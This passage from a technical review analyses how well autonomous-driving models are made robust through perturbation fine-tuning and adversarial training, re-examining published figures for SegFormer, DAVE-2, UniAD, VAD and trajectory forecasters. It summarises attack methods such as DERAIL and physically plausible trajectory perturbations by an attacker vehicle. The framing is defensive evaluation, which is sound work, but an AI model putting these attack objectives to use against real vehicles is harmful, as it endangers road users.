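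A filter such as falling snow leaves the road in the same place in the image, so each pixel's original label, such as road or pavement, stays correct and SegFormer could learn from it. Lambertenghi and colleagues left out shifts and changes of scale for this network because every label would have had to move with its pixel.

Steering is more complicated. A disturbed copy of a recorded image can keep the original steering command, so it needs no new label, but the copies show the road only from places where the original driver drove. The simulator study avoided this limit by letting DAVE-2 drift while a conventional controller supplied the correct commands. Doing the same on a public street would be risky, and the street study reused the recorded commands.

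### Simulated fog, rain and darkness

SegFormer was first trained on three computer-rendered street scenes in sunny weather. Lambertenghi and colleagues then fine-tuned it on perturbed images of a fourth scene and tested it on a fifth, which the dataset provides in six kinds of weather. The overlap score rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. In sunny weather it rose from 0.663 to 0.718, and the gains in morning, overcast and sunset light were similar to that. The filters used to perturb the images included an imitation of fog but none of rain, yet the score rose more in rain.

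The test for DAVE-2 was whether it could complete a set of simulated roads. Jitter, measured only on completed drives, is how quickly the car moves sideways within its lane relative to the lane's width.

| Simulated weather | Success before | Success after | Jitter before | Jitter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% | 78% | 2.32% | 5.20% |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% | 2.56% | 4.47% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
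| Snow | 35% | 78% | 3.08% | 4.39% |
| Moonlight | 21% | 78% | 2.68% | 3.98% |
| Starlight | 21% | 78% | 2.78% | 3.29% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | 4.18% | 3.93% |
| Dark, overcast | 5% as printed, probably 50% | 85% | 2.66% | 3.33% |

The 5 per cent success rate printed for the darkest setting cannot be right. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they used 15 test roads, but every other success rate for DAVE-2 fits 14, and no whole number of completed roads out of either total gives 5 per cent. They count seven failures in that setting, which would mean a success rate of 50 per cent on 14 roads. If that count is correct, fine-tuning improved the result by about 35 percentage points, not the 80 they report.

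Jitter rose in every condition except fog and more than doubled in clear weather. Part of the increase may come from how jitter is measured, since the fine-tuned model completed more roads and the additional ones were presumably harder. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat the increase as a real loss of smoothness and recommend that future work weigh it against the gain in robustness.

### How much came from new roads and new data?

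Fine-tuning exposed both models to new places as well as new disturbances. No control model was fine-tuned on clean images of the same places, so the improvement in bad weather combines at least two effects.

In sunny, morning, overcast and sunset light, where the original SegFormer already did well, fine-tuning produced an average gain of about 0.05, probably mostly because of the additional scene. Subtracting this from the gains in fog and rain leaves about 0.10 and 0.21 respectively, as a rough estimate of the filters' contribution. This assumes that a new scene helps equally in all weather, which nobody has checked, but the estimate for rain would stay positive even with a fairly large error.

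DAVE-2 was weaker to begin with, failing on five of the 14 roads even in clear weather. After fine-tuning it failed on three. The two new roads used in fine-tuning are a more likely reason for this improvement, since weather cannot explain a gain in clear conditions and five of the test roads differed drastically from the original training roads. In bad weather the gains were mostly larger, with DAVE-2 succeeding on five more roads in rain, six more in snow and eight more in moonlight. After fine-tuning, it failed on exactly three roads in each of clear weather, rain, snow, moonlight and starlight. If these were the same three roads each time, the weather had almost stopped mattering and the shape of the road caused the remaining failures.

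Some of the gain may also have come from practice at getting back on course. DAVE-2 had originally learned from a controller that drove without mistakes, so its training data included few images taken from the edge of the lane. During fine-tuning, the disturbed images pushed it off course and the controller recorded how to get back, which would help in any weather. A control experiment could have DAVE-2 drive the new roads with clean images while something else, such as small random changes to the steering, pushed it off course.

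### Mud, glare and rain on a real street

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tried the method on a real car, a Volkswagen Passat. They assembled 72 perturbations, 41 for cameras and 31 for LiDAR, and tested them on two driving systems. One was a network modelled on DAVE-2 that steered from camera images. The other was a modular stack that used LiDAR and found obstacles by grouping nearby laser points into clusters. They fine-tuned only the camera model, because this clustering is a fixed geometric procedure with no trained network.

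The camera model had trained on 292,000 images and their steering commands from 150 drives. For fine-tuning, Lambertenghi and colleagues made one perturbed copy of each image, with a random effect at a random strength, and added the copies to the clean originals. This doubled the training data without new recordings. The fine-tuned model saw no new roads or road positions, so these cannot explain any improvement, as they might in the simulator results. It did receive further training, but the original had already trained until its results stopped improving, so more training on the same clean images would probably have changed little.

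The test took place on a 450-metre public street with a 30 km/h speed limit, three bends, no lane markings and cars parked partly in the driving lane. Each model drove the full street three times in each condition, and the two models alternated so that both faced similar weather. In the table, deviation is the average sideways distance (presumably in metres) from a reference path based on three normal drives. For failed runs, it covers only the part before the failure.

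| Condition | Original: runs completed | Fine-tuned: runs completed | How the original failed | Deviation: original | Deviation: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No failures | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Left the road; collision | 1.84 | 1.21 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Oversteered twice; collision | 1.78 | 1.34 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Three collisions | 2.08 | 1.12 |
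| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Collision; oversteered twice | 1.74 | 1.47 |

The fine-tuned model completed all 12 runs in adverse conditions, and the original completed one. Two of the original's three runs in glare ended before covering 15 per cent of the street. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but 12 successes alone do not rule out a failure rate of about one in five for the fine-tuned model. The 12 runs covered only 5.4 kilometres in total.

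Steering also became smoother in normal weather, where the average change between successive commands fell from 0.64 to 0.44. In the simulator, DAVE-2's steering became less smooth. The two results may not conflict, because the studies define jitter differently. The difference may also come from the training data, since the street model kept all its clean images while the simulator model spent its fine-tuning epoch on perturbed recordings.

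The fine-tuned model had already trained on synthetic raindrops, sun glare and dark splatter, which resemble three of the four adverse conditions. Only the wet road had no obvious counterpart. The resemblance was crude, however. The original model failed every run with real raindrops, but in a separate test on a shorter stretch of the same street it coped with synthetic ones at full strength. Its failures with real drops came between 35 and 61 per cent of the way along the full route, after the point where the shorter stretch begins, so a difficult opening section cannot explain the difference. Training on synthetic drops too mild to stop the original model still seems to have helped the fine-tuned model cope with real drops that the original could not handle.

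The most serious limitation is that training and testing used the same street. Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded the training data in autumn and tested in winter, after the parked cars had moved, so the network could not simply repeat a memorised path. It could still have learned to recognise permanent features, such as a particular wall, through a dirty windscreen, and such a network may fail on a street it has never seen. The size of the benefit on an unfamiliar route is unknown, and they plan to test more routes.

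The street also has no intersections or pedestrian crossings, and the network controlled only the steering while the car moved at a fixed 20 km/h. The experiment shows a large improvement at following a narrow street in bad visibility, but it did not test giving way, merging or any other manoeuvre that depends on what another driver will do.

### Offline error and failures on the road

A quick way to rank perturbations for fine-tuning is to run the model on recorded images and measure how much each one changes the output. In their 2026 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested whether such a ranking predicts what happens in the car. They first applied every perturbation to a recording of about two minutes. They then injected the ones that ran fast enough into the car's live sensor data, starting at the greatest strength and reducing it after each failure.

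For the camera model, the rank correlation between offline steering error and failure on the street was 0.56, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. This suggests that offline error is useful for predicting failure on the street but a poor basis for choosing what to train on. None of the five worst cases offline was among the five worst on the street, but this is weaker evidence. Each effect at each strength seems to have had a single run in the car, so its failure rate could only be 0 or 100 per cent. Many more than five cases must have tied for worst, so any list of five among them is arbitrary.

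Offline steering error can be a misleading guide to how well a car will drive. Synthetic raindrops produced an average squared steering error of 0.80 offline, yet the car completed its route with the raindrops at full strength. A glass-blur filter produced an error of only about 0.2, but the car oversteered at the three highest strengths. Averages also hide brief spikes. All but one of the camera perturbations caused at least one steering change of more than a sixth of a turn of the wheel. Where an error happens matters too. The failures clustered on a few parts of the street, and a deviation that is harmless on a straight section can make the car hit a parked vehicle just after a bend.

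The link between lost detections and failures was even weaker for the LiDAR stack, with a rank correlation of 0.40. One kind of random noise left 96 per cent of detections intact on average, yet the car failed at every noise strength. Thinning out the laser points removed about a quarter of detections but caused no failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that in some runs the system briefly lost parked vehicles and then detected them again. These gaps were too short to change the average over all scans much, but they may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

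Even in offline tests, fine-tuning can improve one measure and worsen another. *RoCA* (2025) tests an end-to-end planner, SparseDrive-S, after further training on degraded images with the true paths as labels. With motion blur, its path error fell from 0.729 to 0.573 metres and its collision rate from 0.369 to 0.118 per cent. In low light, its path error fell from 0.577 to 0.547 metres, but its collision rate rose from 0.145 to 0.228 per cent. Evidently, a planner's average position can improve slightly while it makes more errors near other vehicles. SegFormer's better overlap scores in fog and rain are also offline results, and nobody has shown that they lead to better driving.

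### From one disturbance to another

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude from their street tests that variety in training can make up for a lack of realism. Research on image classifiers offers a reason why this might be so. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how similar two image effects look to a neural network. For an effect t, they averaged the change that it causes in the network's last hidden layer:

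f(t) = E[ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

where h(x) is the layer's output for image x. They then defined the distance from a training list A to a test corruption c as the distance to the nearest sample on the list:

d(A, c) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖

with the last average taken over random versions of the corruption. They trained classifiers on 512 combinations of nine simple effects and tested them on 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between this distance and the classifier's error was above 0.6. Laying shifted copies of an image over each other, for instance, looks much like motion blur, and classifiers that had trained on such overlays handled motion blur better without ever having seen it. Training on colour changes gave no such benefit.

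The formula uses the nearest sample rather than the average because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on noisy images stayed low until the mixture contained almost no noise. This may explain the street results, because 292,000 copies spread over 41 effects is about 7,000 images per effect. The model was therefore trained on thousands of images with crude raindrops, even though most of the effects had nothing to do with rain.

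By the same reasoning, training should help much less with a corruption unlike anything on the list. Mintun and colleagues built a second set of corruptions that differed from the usual ones but were equally hard for a classifier with ordinary training. AugMix, a popular method that blends simple effects, cut the error from 27.0 to 11.1 per cent on the usual set and from 27.1 to 16.0 per cent on the new one, so much of the benefit remained. The benefit also varied between corruptions. In their tests on larger photographs, the strongest combination of methods reduced the error by 31 percentage points on one new corruption and by about two on another.

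Fine-tuning on one kind of image degradation sometimes doesn't help with another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of a vision transformer, a type of network that many VLAs use to process images. They used 10,000 photographs with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9 to 75.3 per cent, but made almost no difference on noisy images. Training on noise also made almost no difference on blurred images. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same.

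Gao and colleagues describe blur as a low-frequency corruption and noise as a high-frequency one. Low frequencies are the broad patterns of light and dark in an image, and high frequencies are the fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel. In these terms, robustness gained in one frequency range did not carry over to the other, though only one corruption represented each range. They also found that the fine-tuned model arrived at the right class in an earlier layer, but its internal features for a blurred image were no more similar to those for the sharp original than before fine-tuning. This would be consistent with the model having learned what blurred objects look like rather than how to disregard disturbances in general.

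An older analysis, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), sorts the same corruptions differently. It groups many kinds of blur with noise because both mainly affect fine detail, which blur removes. In the experiments it discusses, training on noise improved accuracy on many blurred images. Those experiments used convolutional networks, whereas Gao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a large transformer already trained on millions of images. The difference in architecture or in training could explain the disagreement, so a developer cannot tell from these results whether training on noise will help with blur.

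Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noise both lowered a classifier's accuracy in synthetic fog and at low contrast. With the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. According to them, both methods make a classifier rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, and fog disturbs the broad patterns most. A car whose classifier was trained against faint pixel attacks might therefore perform worse in fog than one with no defence.

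Yin and colleagues generated random noise with the same strength at each frequency as their synthetic fog. Training on this noise lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. This may be because fog washes out a whole scene in a coherent way, which random noise does not do even when its frequencies match. AutoAugment, which trains on a wide variety of image changes, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions the researchers tested.

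Later results are similar. *AR2* (2025) describes a method for repairing an image classifier against one corruption at a time. On a standard set of corrupted photographs, robustness stayed the same or improved in 138 of 210 cases and got worse in the other 72. *REDACT* (2026) reports tests of walking robots that steer by depth images. These tests are closer to driving than image classification is, because the robot's movements change what it sees next. Training on any one of four corruptions helped unevenly with the other three.

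All these comparisons train and test on synthetic corruptions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested a large set of pixel-labelling networks on artificially degraded street scenes and on photographs of real bad weather. Networks that scored well on the synthetic corruptions overall tended to score well in real conditions, with a correlation of 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between changed brightness and real night scenes. Scores under a frost filter, which lays a picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than scores under the fog filter did.

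These correlations concern testing, not training, and images that make a poor test could still be useful for training. They are still a reason for caution about the gains in fog and darkness, which were among DAVE-2's largest in the simulator. The street study cannot show whether those gains carry over to real conditions, because the car never drove in real fog or at night. It did not drive with simulated fog either, because the fog filter took almost 0.3 seconds per image, which was too slow for a moving car.

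A model can also adapt while driving, so developers don't have to list the conditions beforehand. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for such a method across six models. In severe synthetic fog, the method recovered 57.6 per cent of the loss in path accuracy but removed only 23.3 per cent of the increase in collisions. The figures were 26.0 and 19.9 per cent for snow, and 24.7 and 32.2 per cent for changes in brightness, so at least two-thirds of the added collisions remained in all three conditions.

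## Can a whole end-to-end driving model be trained against attack?

In low light, further training brought the planner SparseDrive-S closer to the human driver's path but made it collide more often. The two measures can diverge because an end-to-end model has several stages between the camera image and the path, and an error in one stage may grow or fade in the next. Training such a model adversarially therefore requires choosing which error to search for. Zhang and colleagues proposed an answer in September 2024 with Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training (MA2T), which they describe as the first adversarial training for end-to-end driving models. They fine-tuned two models with it. On recorded drives, UniAD became clearly more robust, but VAD, which represents lanes and other vehicles as lines and points, seems to have lost more than it gained.

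### Which error should the attack maximise?

Ordinary adversarial training changes pixels to raise a single loss. UniAD has five modules, each with its own loss, and these losses differ in size and in how much they matter to the planned path. If the tracker misplaces a car parked across the street by a metre, the path may not change at all, but a smaller error in the distance to the car ahead could cause a crash. The tracking loss does not weight errors by their effect on the path, so neither does an attack on it. An attack on the planning loss alone would target errors that affect the path, but the earlier modules would get little training against other errors.

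Recent attacks show how much a planner's choice between candidate paths matters. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) studied four planners that choose from a fixed set of candidates. DiffusionDrive starts from a small set of typical paths and refines them in two steps. The other three are versions of GTRS, which choose from 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 stored paths. In all four, a learned component called the scoring head rates the candidates using features from the camera images, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. Suppose that braking scores 2.0 and driving on scores 1.8. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.11 and raises the second by 0.11 switches the plan to driving on, although it hardly changes either score.

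Bouzidi and colleagues' own attack, DERAIL, pushes the planned path towards three kinds of unsafe driving: moving forward regardless of traffic, leaving the lane, and braking suddenly. Choosing the highest-scoring path has no useful gradient, so DERAIL works on an average of the candidate paths, weighted towards higher scores. They compared it with three attacks that maximise other errors. All four changed only the front camera image. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planner was at fault for a collision.

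| Attack | What it maximises | DiffusionDrive | GTRS-DP | GTRS-Aug | GTRS-Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.0 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Encoder attack | Change in the image features | 1.0 | 16.0 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| Untargeted PGD | The planner's training loss | 9.1 | 29.8 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| DP-Attacker | Error in generating the path | 21.0 | 17.9 | 30.8 | 7.5 |
| DERAIL | Unsafe movement | 38.4 | 50.7 | 45.0 | 25.8 |

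The encoder attack did not change DiffusionDrive's collision rate, and only DERAIL noticeably raised GTRS-Dense's. A developer who trained GTRS-Dense against any of the other three attacks would be using perturbations that cause almost no extra collisions. DERAIL and DP-Attacker used the same perturbation budget (8/255) and the same PGD procedure, so these do not explain the difference between their results. Bouzidi and colleagues also measured how closely each attack's gradient aligned with the gradient of a separate collision loss, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on two recorded drives, and DP-Attacker was close to zero on both.

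Objectives can conflict when they are added together. When Bouzidi and colleagues removed the sudden-braking term in a separate test, DERAIL's collision rate on GTRS-Dense rose from 49 to 57 per cent, presumably because a car cannot brake hard and keep driving forward at the same time. The rate rose slightly on two of the other three planners and fell on the third.

An attack with several objectives can favour one of them even when they do not conflict. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) attacked steering and speed together on older end-to-end networks, searching for one faint pattern that would work on every frame of a recording. In one recording with a black car, equal weights on the two objectives produced a speed error of 23.9 km/h but a steering error of only 9.6 degrees. The speed error had grown quickly at the start of the search, while the steering error had hardly grown.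 *UniAda*'s method moves weight to the objective that lags behind. With it, the steering error nearly doubled to 18.6 degrees, and the speed error barely changed, at 23.8 km/h. Since the inner step of adversarial training is itself an attack, a poor balance between losses could leave the model almost untrained against some errors.

### Noise between the modules

MA2T adds noise to the inputs of several modules in the model at once. The idea comes from *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used this kind of noise as an attack. In UniAD, Zhang and colleagues add noise at five module inputs, so it affects the features passed between modules as well as the camera images.

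For each batch of recorded driving, the inner step looks for the noise at all five inputs that most increases one total loss, which combines the losses of all the modules:

δ₁*, …, δ₅* = argmax over δ₁, …, δ₅ of L_total(θ, x, δ₁, …, δ₅)

Each δ has its own budget. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient at every input, so five sources of noise do not require five separate attacks. The outer step then lowers a weighted sum of the module losses:

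w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₅L₅

Every 100 batches, MA2T recalculates the weights w from how quickly each loss has been falling. Zhang and colleagues ran this for three epochs.

Choosing the noise to raise one total loss means that each module is trained against noise that can also cause errors in later modules. Noise added to the tracker's output features, for instance, can raise the total by disrupting the forecasts, the occupancy predictions or the planned path. Noise at the planner's input can affect only the planning loss, because no module comes after the planner. Noise added later in the chain therefore targets the path more directly. Image noise can affect every loss, so the search will mainly raise whichever is largest or easiest to increase.

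Feature noise is harder to check than pixel noise. A person can look at a slightly altered image and confirm that the right answer has not changed, but cannot do this with a vector of track features. If the noise is allowed to be large enough, it could turn the features of a car going straight into those of a turning car. The recorded answer would then be wrong for the altered features, and training would teach the forecaster to ignore real signs of a turn.

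### A weight update with numbers

The weights are meant to keep one module from falling behind while another improves. Zhang and colleagues use the ratio between new and old loss to set them, but their pseudocode inverts the ratio in their equation, which would push the weights in the opposite direction. The example below uses invented losses and a simplified version of the rule, in the direction that keeps training balanced. Each new weight is the fraction of a module's loss that remains after 100 batches, divided by the average fraction for all five modules.

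| Module | Loss before | Loss after | Share left | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Mapping | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Motion forecasting | 1.50 | 1.425 | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Occupancy | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Planning | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Motion forecasting has improved least, so its weight rises to 1.12 and its share of the total loss grows from 19 to 21 per cent. Tracking still makes up 40 per cent of the total and planning only 5 per cent. This kind of rule responds to how fast the losses fall and barely changes their sizes. If the planning loss starts out small, the model's updates still depend mostly on the other modules.

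The weights moved even less in the actual training. Zhang and colleagues report values between 0.981 and 1.023, so no module's weight was ever more than about 4 per cent above another's, although the rule as printed would cause much larger swings. Such a small adjustment probably contributed little to robustness, and most of any gain would then have come from the noise.

### Path error on recorded drives

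Zhang and colleagues tested the models on nuScenes. The table gives the path error in metres, and its last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

| | UniAD, original | UniAD, after MA2T | VAD, original | VAD, after MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Under PGD | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Added by the attack | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.19 |

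For UniAD, the defence removed two-thirds of the error that the attack added, but increased the error on clean images by 20 centimetres. It would therefore lower the average error only for a car under attack more than about 22 per cent of the time. The average is a harsh way to judge a safety measure, since a single large error can cause a crash and 20 centimetres usually will not. Still, 1.72 metres is a large error. A car two metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres to spare on each side, although part of the path error may lie along the road, making the car only early or late.

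The figures for VAD are odd because, after MA2T, the model planned better paths under attack than on clean images. Its error on clean images was 1.08 metres, and its worst-case error must be at least that high because an attacker can always leave the images unchanged. PGD had hardly harmed the original model, whose error under attack was only 0.93 metres. A stronger attack might have hurt the original far more, so these four numbers do not prove that MA2T made VAD less robust, but they are no evidence that it made VAD more robust.

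One possible reason is that PGD was raising the total loss, which can go up while the path improves. Another is that VAD, after three epochs of training on disturbed inputs, had come to rely on features distorted by the noise, so that clean inputs were unfamiliar. The rise in clean error from 0.73 to 1.08 metres, nearly 50%, fits this second explanation. The voxel-based LiDAR detectors that scored higher under attack than on clean scans had a similar problem.

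Zhang and colleagues also report a gain of 0.58 metres for VAD in their text, but their table shows a gain of 0.04 metres under PGD. A gain of 0.58 would reduce the error from 0.93 metres to 0.35, less than half the original model's error on clean images. The figure may belong to a different attack, or it may be a mistake. They report that MA2T outperforms other training methods by 5 to 10 per cent overall, a margin small enough for a reporting mistake of this size to matter.

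### Driving in CARLA

VAD's results look much better in closed-loop simulation than on recorded drives. Its driving score was 37.72 without an attack and 25.64 under attack. After MA2T, its score under attack was 35.39 according to the paper's table, a recovery of about 80 per cent of the loss, but the text gives 26.87. If the text is correct, MA2T recovered only about 10 per cent of the loss, and the simulator result is nearly as weak as the one on recorded drives.

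The higher figure is possible. Path error counts harmless departures as mistakes, so a defended model could score poorly on recordings and still stay on the road. Zhang and colleagues also found that MA2T improved resilience to natural corruptions in CARLA, although adversarial training had made image classifiers worse in synthetic fog. Noise on internal features may have a different effect from noise on pixels because it does not train the first layers to rely less on fine detail in the image.

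Even without an attack, these models drove badly. VAD scored 37.72 out of 100, and UniAD merged successfully in only 4.11 per cent of undisturbed cases. Adversarial training has little merging skill to protect in UniAD, which would still fail about 23 merges out of 24 even if MA2T cancelled every effect of the noise.

MA2T has no obvious way to improve on that. It perturbs features that describe other vehicles, but the model is still trained to predict the movements in the recording, where nobody reacts to its plans. The model therefore learns to make the same forecast from noisier information, but not what another driver would do if the car moved over a little earlier.

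*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a different closed-loop platform, on which UniAD and VAD did much better in ordinary traffic, both completing more than 80 per cent of the route. Their performance dropped notably when the surrounding vehicles moved in ways chosen to cause trouble. In one example, UniAD's planned path began to swerve away from the other vehicle but still led to a collision. In a conflict at an intersection, VAD took no evasive action. The difficulty came from how the other vehicles moved, so a defence against noise in the images or features would not have addressed it.

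### Which parts of the training matter

Zhang and colleagues ran ablations, which change or remove one part of a method at a time. Of the places where they added noise, the interface between tracking and motion forecasting mattered most. This fits UniAD's design, in which nearly all the model's information about other road users passes through that interface to the forecasts and then to the planner. An error there can make a waiting car look as if it is pulling out. Training on disturbed tracks is also the closest MA2T comes to training the model's predictions of what other drivers will do, though the disturbance is random-looking noise in a vector and not a change in anyone's driving.

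They also froze individual modules, keeping a module's parameters fixed while the others trained. Freezing the planner did the most damage. The features from earlier modules change during fine-tuning, and a frozen planner can't adapt to them or to the noise that still reaches it. A developer therefore cannot make UniAD robust by retraining only its perception modules.

The same problem can occur in a modular stack. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, examines an agent in which one network marks the lane in the camera image and a second network steers using both the image and the marked lane. Noise in the image therefore reaches the steering network both directly and through the marked lane, and training the lane detector against attack would protect only the second route.

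The sizes of the ablation effects are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report ablation errors of 1.23 to 1.31 metres, which do not match the 1.72 metres in their main results for UniAD under PGD. The ablation errors are close to UniAD's error on clean images after MA2T, so the ablations may have used a weaker attack or a different average. The order of importance could still be right, but the figures are not reliable enough to calculate how much each part of the method contributes.

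Zhang and colleagues also tested MA2T with adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows the defence knows which inputs received noise in training and which total loss the search maximised. Such an attacker could repeat that search with more steps, but changing the objective is a more telling test, because MA2T trained the model against noise that raises the total loss. On GTRS-Dense, attacks that raised other losses caused almost no additional collisions, while one aimed at unsafe movement more than tripled the collision rate. A model trained with MA2T could have the same gap, with good protection against attacks that raise the total loss and much less against a perturbation that ignores the tracker and the map and pushes the path forward.

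### Attacks on newer planners

Much of the later work has attacked end-to-end models without training them to resist. *AD²* (2026) reports that attacks in closed-loop simulation cut driving scores by up to 99 per cent for TransFuser and InterFuser, which combine cameras with LiDAR. It proposes detecting attacks instead of training against them. It also criticises earlier studies, including one that adds noise between modules, for giving the attacker unrealistic access to the model, but this criticism matters less when the noise is used only for training.

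Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked TransFuser and SimLingo, a vision-language-action model. Their method converts the image to a compressed form, changes that slightly, and uses a generative model to produce a new image in a single step, rather than adding noise to pixels within a fixed limit. The changes are smoother than PGD noise and much harder to see. In CARLA, SimLingo completed all ten of its test routes when it was not attacked. When the attack altered one frame in ten, SimLingo completed 17 per cent of the route on average and often left the road. Under PGD, it completed 23 per cent.

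These images are a problem for adversarial training because they may lie outside any pixel budget used in training. A small shift in colour or shading over a large area can exceed 8/255 and still look natural. Zeng and colleagues did not test a defended model, so it is unknown how much training on PGD noise would help. It may not help much, since two epochs on PGD examples barely protected BEVDet from a patterned cylinder on the street.

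The same experiments show why a defence should be judged on more than one closed-loop measure. An attack that shifts the image's colours reduced SimLingo's route completion to zero, but it caused no collisions because the car never set off. PGD let the car travel further but caused an average of 2.4 collisions. A defence that turned the first kind of failure into the second would raise route completion but make the car more dangerous.

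Training on varied images takes less computation than adversarial training, and Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that it gave GTRS-Aug some protection from adversarial patches. For each planner, they optimised a single patch to work in every scene and placed it on the vehicles ahead. In one recorded drive, GTRS-Aug lost less of its overall score than the other three planners. But the percentages for that drive are consistent with only 12 scenes, and GTRS-Aug's collisions rose from two to three. Over all the drives they tested, its collision rate rose from 2.6 to 9.1 per cent, a larger increase than for either of the other GTRS planners. It had no advantage against pixel noise, with a collision rate of 45 per cent under DERAIL.

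DERAIL's objective might be useful for defence. It needs only the planner's own output, not a recorded human path, so a developer could use it in the inner step of adversarial training and keep the usual losses for the outer step. The model would then be trained on the perturbations most likely to make it drive into something. Bouzidi and colleagues do not include such a model in their main comparison. They recommend a separate safety check between the scoring head and the car to reject any path that hits another vehicle or leaves the road.

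A collision check is reliable only if it has accurate information about where the other vehicles are. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense have learned components that predict collisions for each candidate path, but these use the same camera features as the rest of the scoring head. DERAIL still caused collisions in 45 per cent of scenes with GTRS-Aug and 26 per cent with GTRS-Dense. A check that measured distances with LiDAR would at least force the attacker to deceive both the cameras and the LiDAR.

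## Can forecasts of other road users be made robust?

A trajectory prediction network takes the recent positions of nearby road users, often with a map, and produces one or more likely paths for each over the next few seconds. The planner then looks for a path that keeps the vehicle clear of the predicted positions. On nuScenes, the usual input is four positions at half-second intervals, and the output is twelve positions covering the next six seconds.

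The perturbation here is a small change in how another vehicle has moved. An attacker drives near the autonomous car and departs slightly from an ordinary path, so that the attacker's vehicle appears, for instance, to be changing lanes when it is going straight on. In a modular stack, the network receives this path as coordinates in metres, which a person can check more easily than UniAD's feature vectors.

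### Paths that a vehicle could drive

Limiting only how far an attacker can move each recorded position still allows physically impossible driving. Suppose the limit is one metre, and the attacker shifts three consecutive positions by the full metre, forwards, backwards and forwards again along the road. The vehicle's speed then appears to jump by 8 metres per second within half a second, an acceleration of 16 m/s², whereas a top sports car manages about 10 m/s².

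Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, limited the speed, acceleration and change in acceleration that their attack could give a vehicle, based on the spread of those values in each dataset. They also limited how far the attack could shift the vehicle to one metre, because a car in the middle of its lane can move that far without leaving it. Across three forecasting networks and three datasets, the attack raised the average error (the mean distance between forecast and recorded positions) by 167 per cent, and the error at the last position by 150 per cent. In one case, the attack shifted a vehicle beside the car by no more than half a metre, but the forecast showed it cutting in. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the car would have responded by braking at 12 m/s², which is harder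 than most cars can brake.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, objected that these limits were too loose. Accelerations estimated from positions half a second apart are unreliable, and the nuScenes data appear to contain some above 20 m/s². *AdvDO* first reconstructs a dense, drivable path through the recorded points. PGD then adjusts the vehicle's acceleration a and the curvature κ of its path, and a simple vehicle model converts these into speed v and heading θ:

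v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t) · Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t) · κ(t) · Δt

The positions follow from the speed and heading, so a vehicle could drive any path that stays within the limits on acceleration a and curvature κ. The attack still raised average error by more than 50 per cent. For AgentFormer, a network that relates each road user's movements to those of all the others, the error rose from 1.83 to 3.39 metres.

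The earlier attack hardly worked when Cao, Xiao and colleagues held it to realistic limits, raising AgentFormer's error only to 1.88 metres. Some of its original effect may therefore have come from paths that no car could drive. The attack may also have been weak under these limits because its search method shrinks the whole perturbation whenever any part breaks one.

Ordinary adversarial training against *AdvDO* reduced AgentFormer's error under that attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres, removing about half of the error the attack had added. But on undisturbed data, the share of forecasts that strayed too far from the recorded path rose from 28.2 to 35.1 per cent, and the share that left the road rose from 4.7 to 8.1 per cent. Training on the earlier attack instead raised the error under that attack from 2.34 to 2.72 metres.

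### RobustTraj step by step

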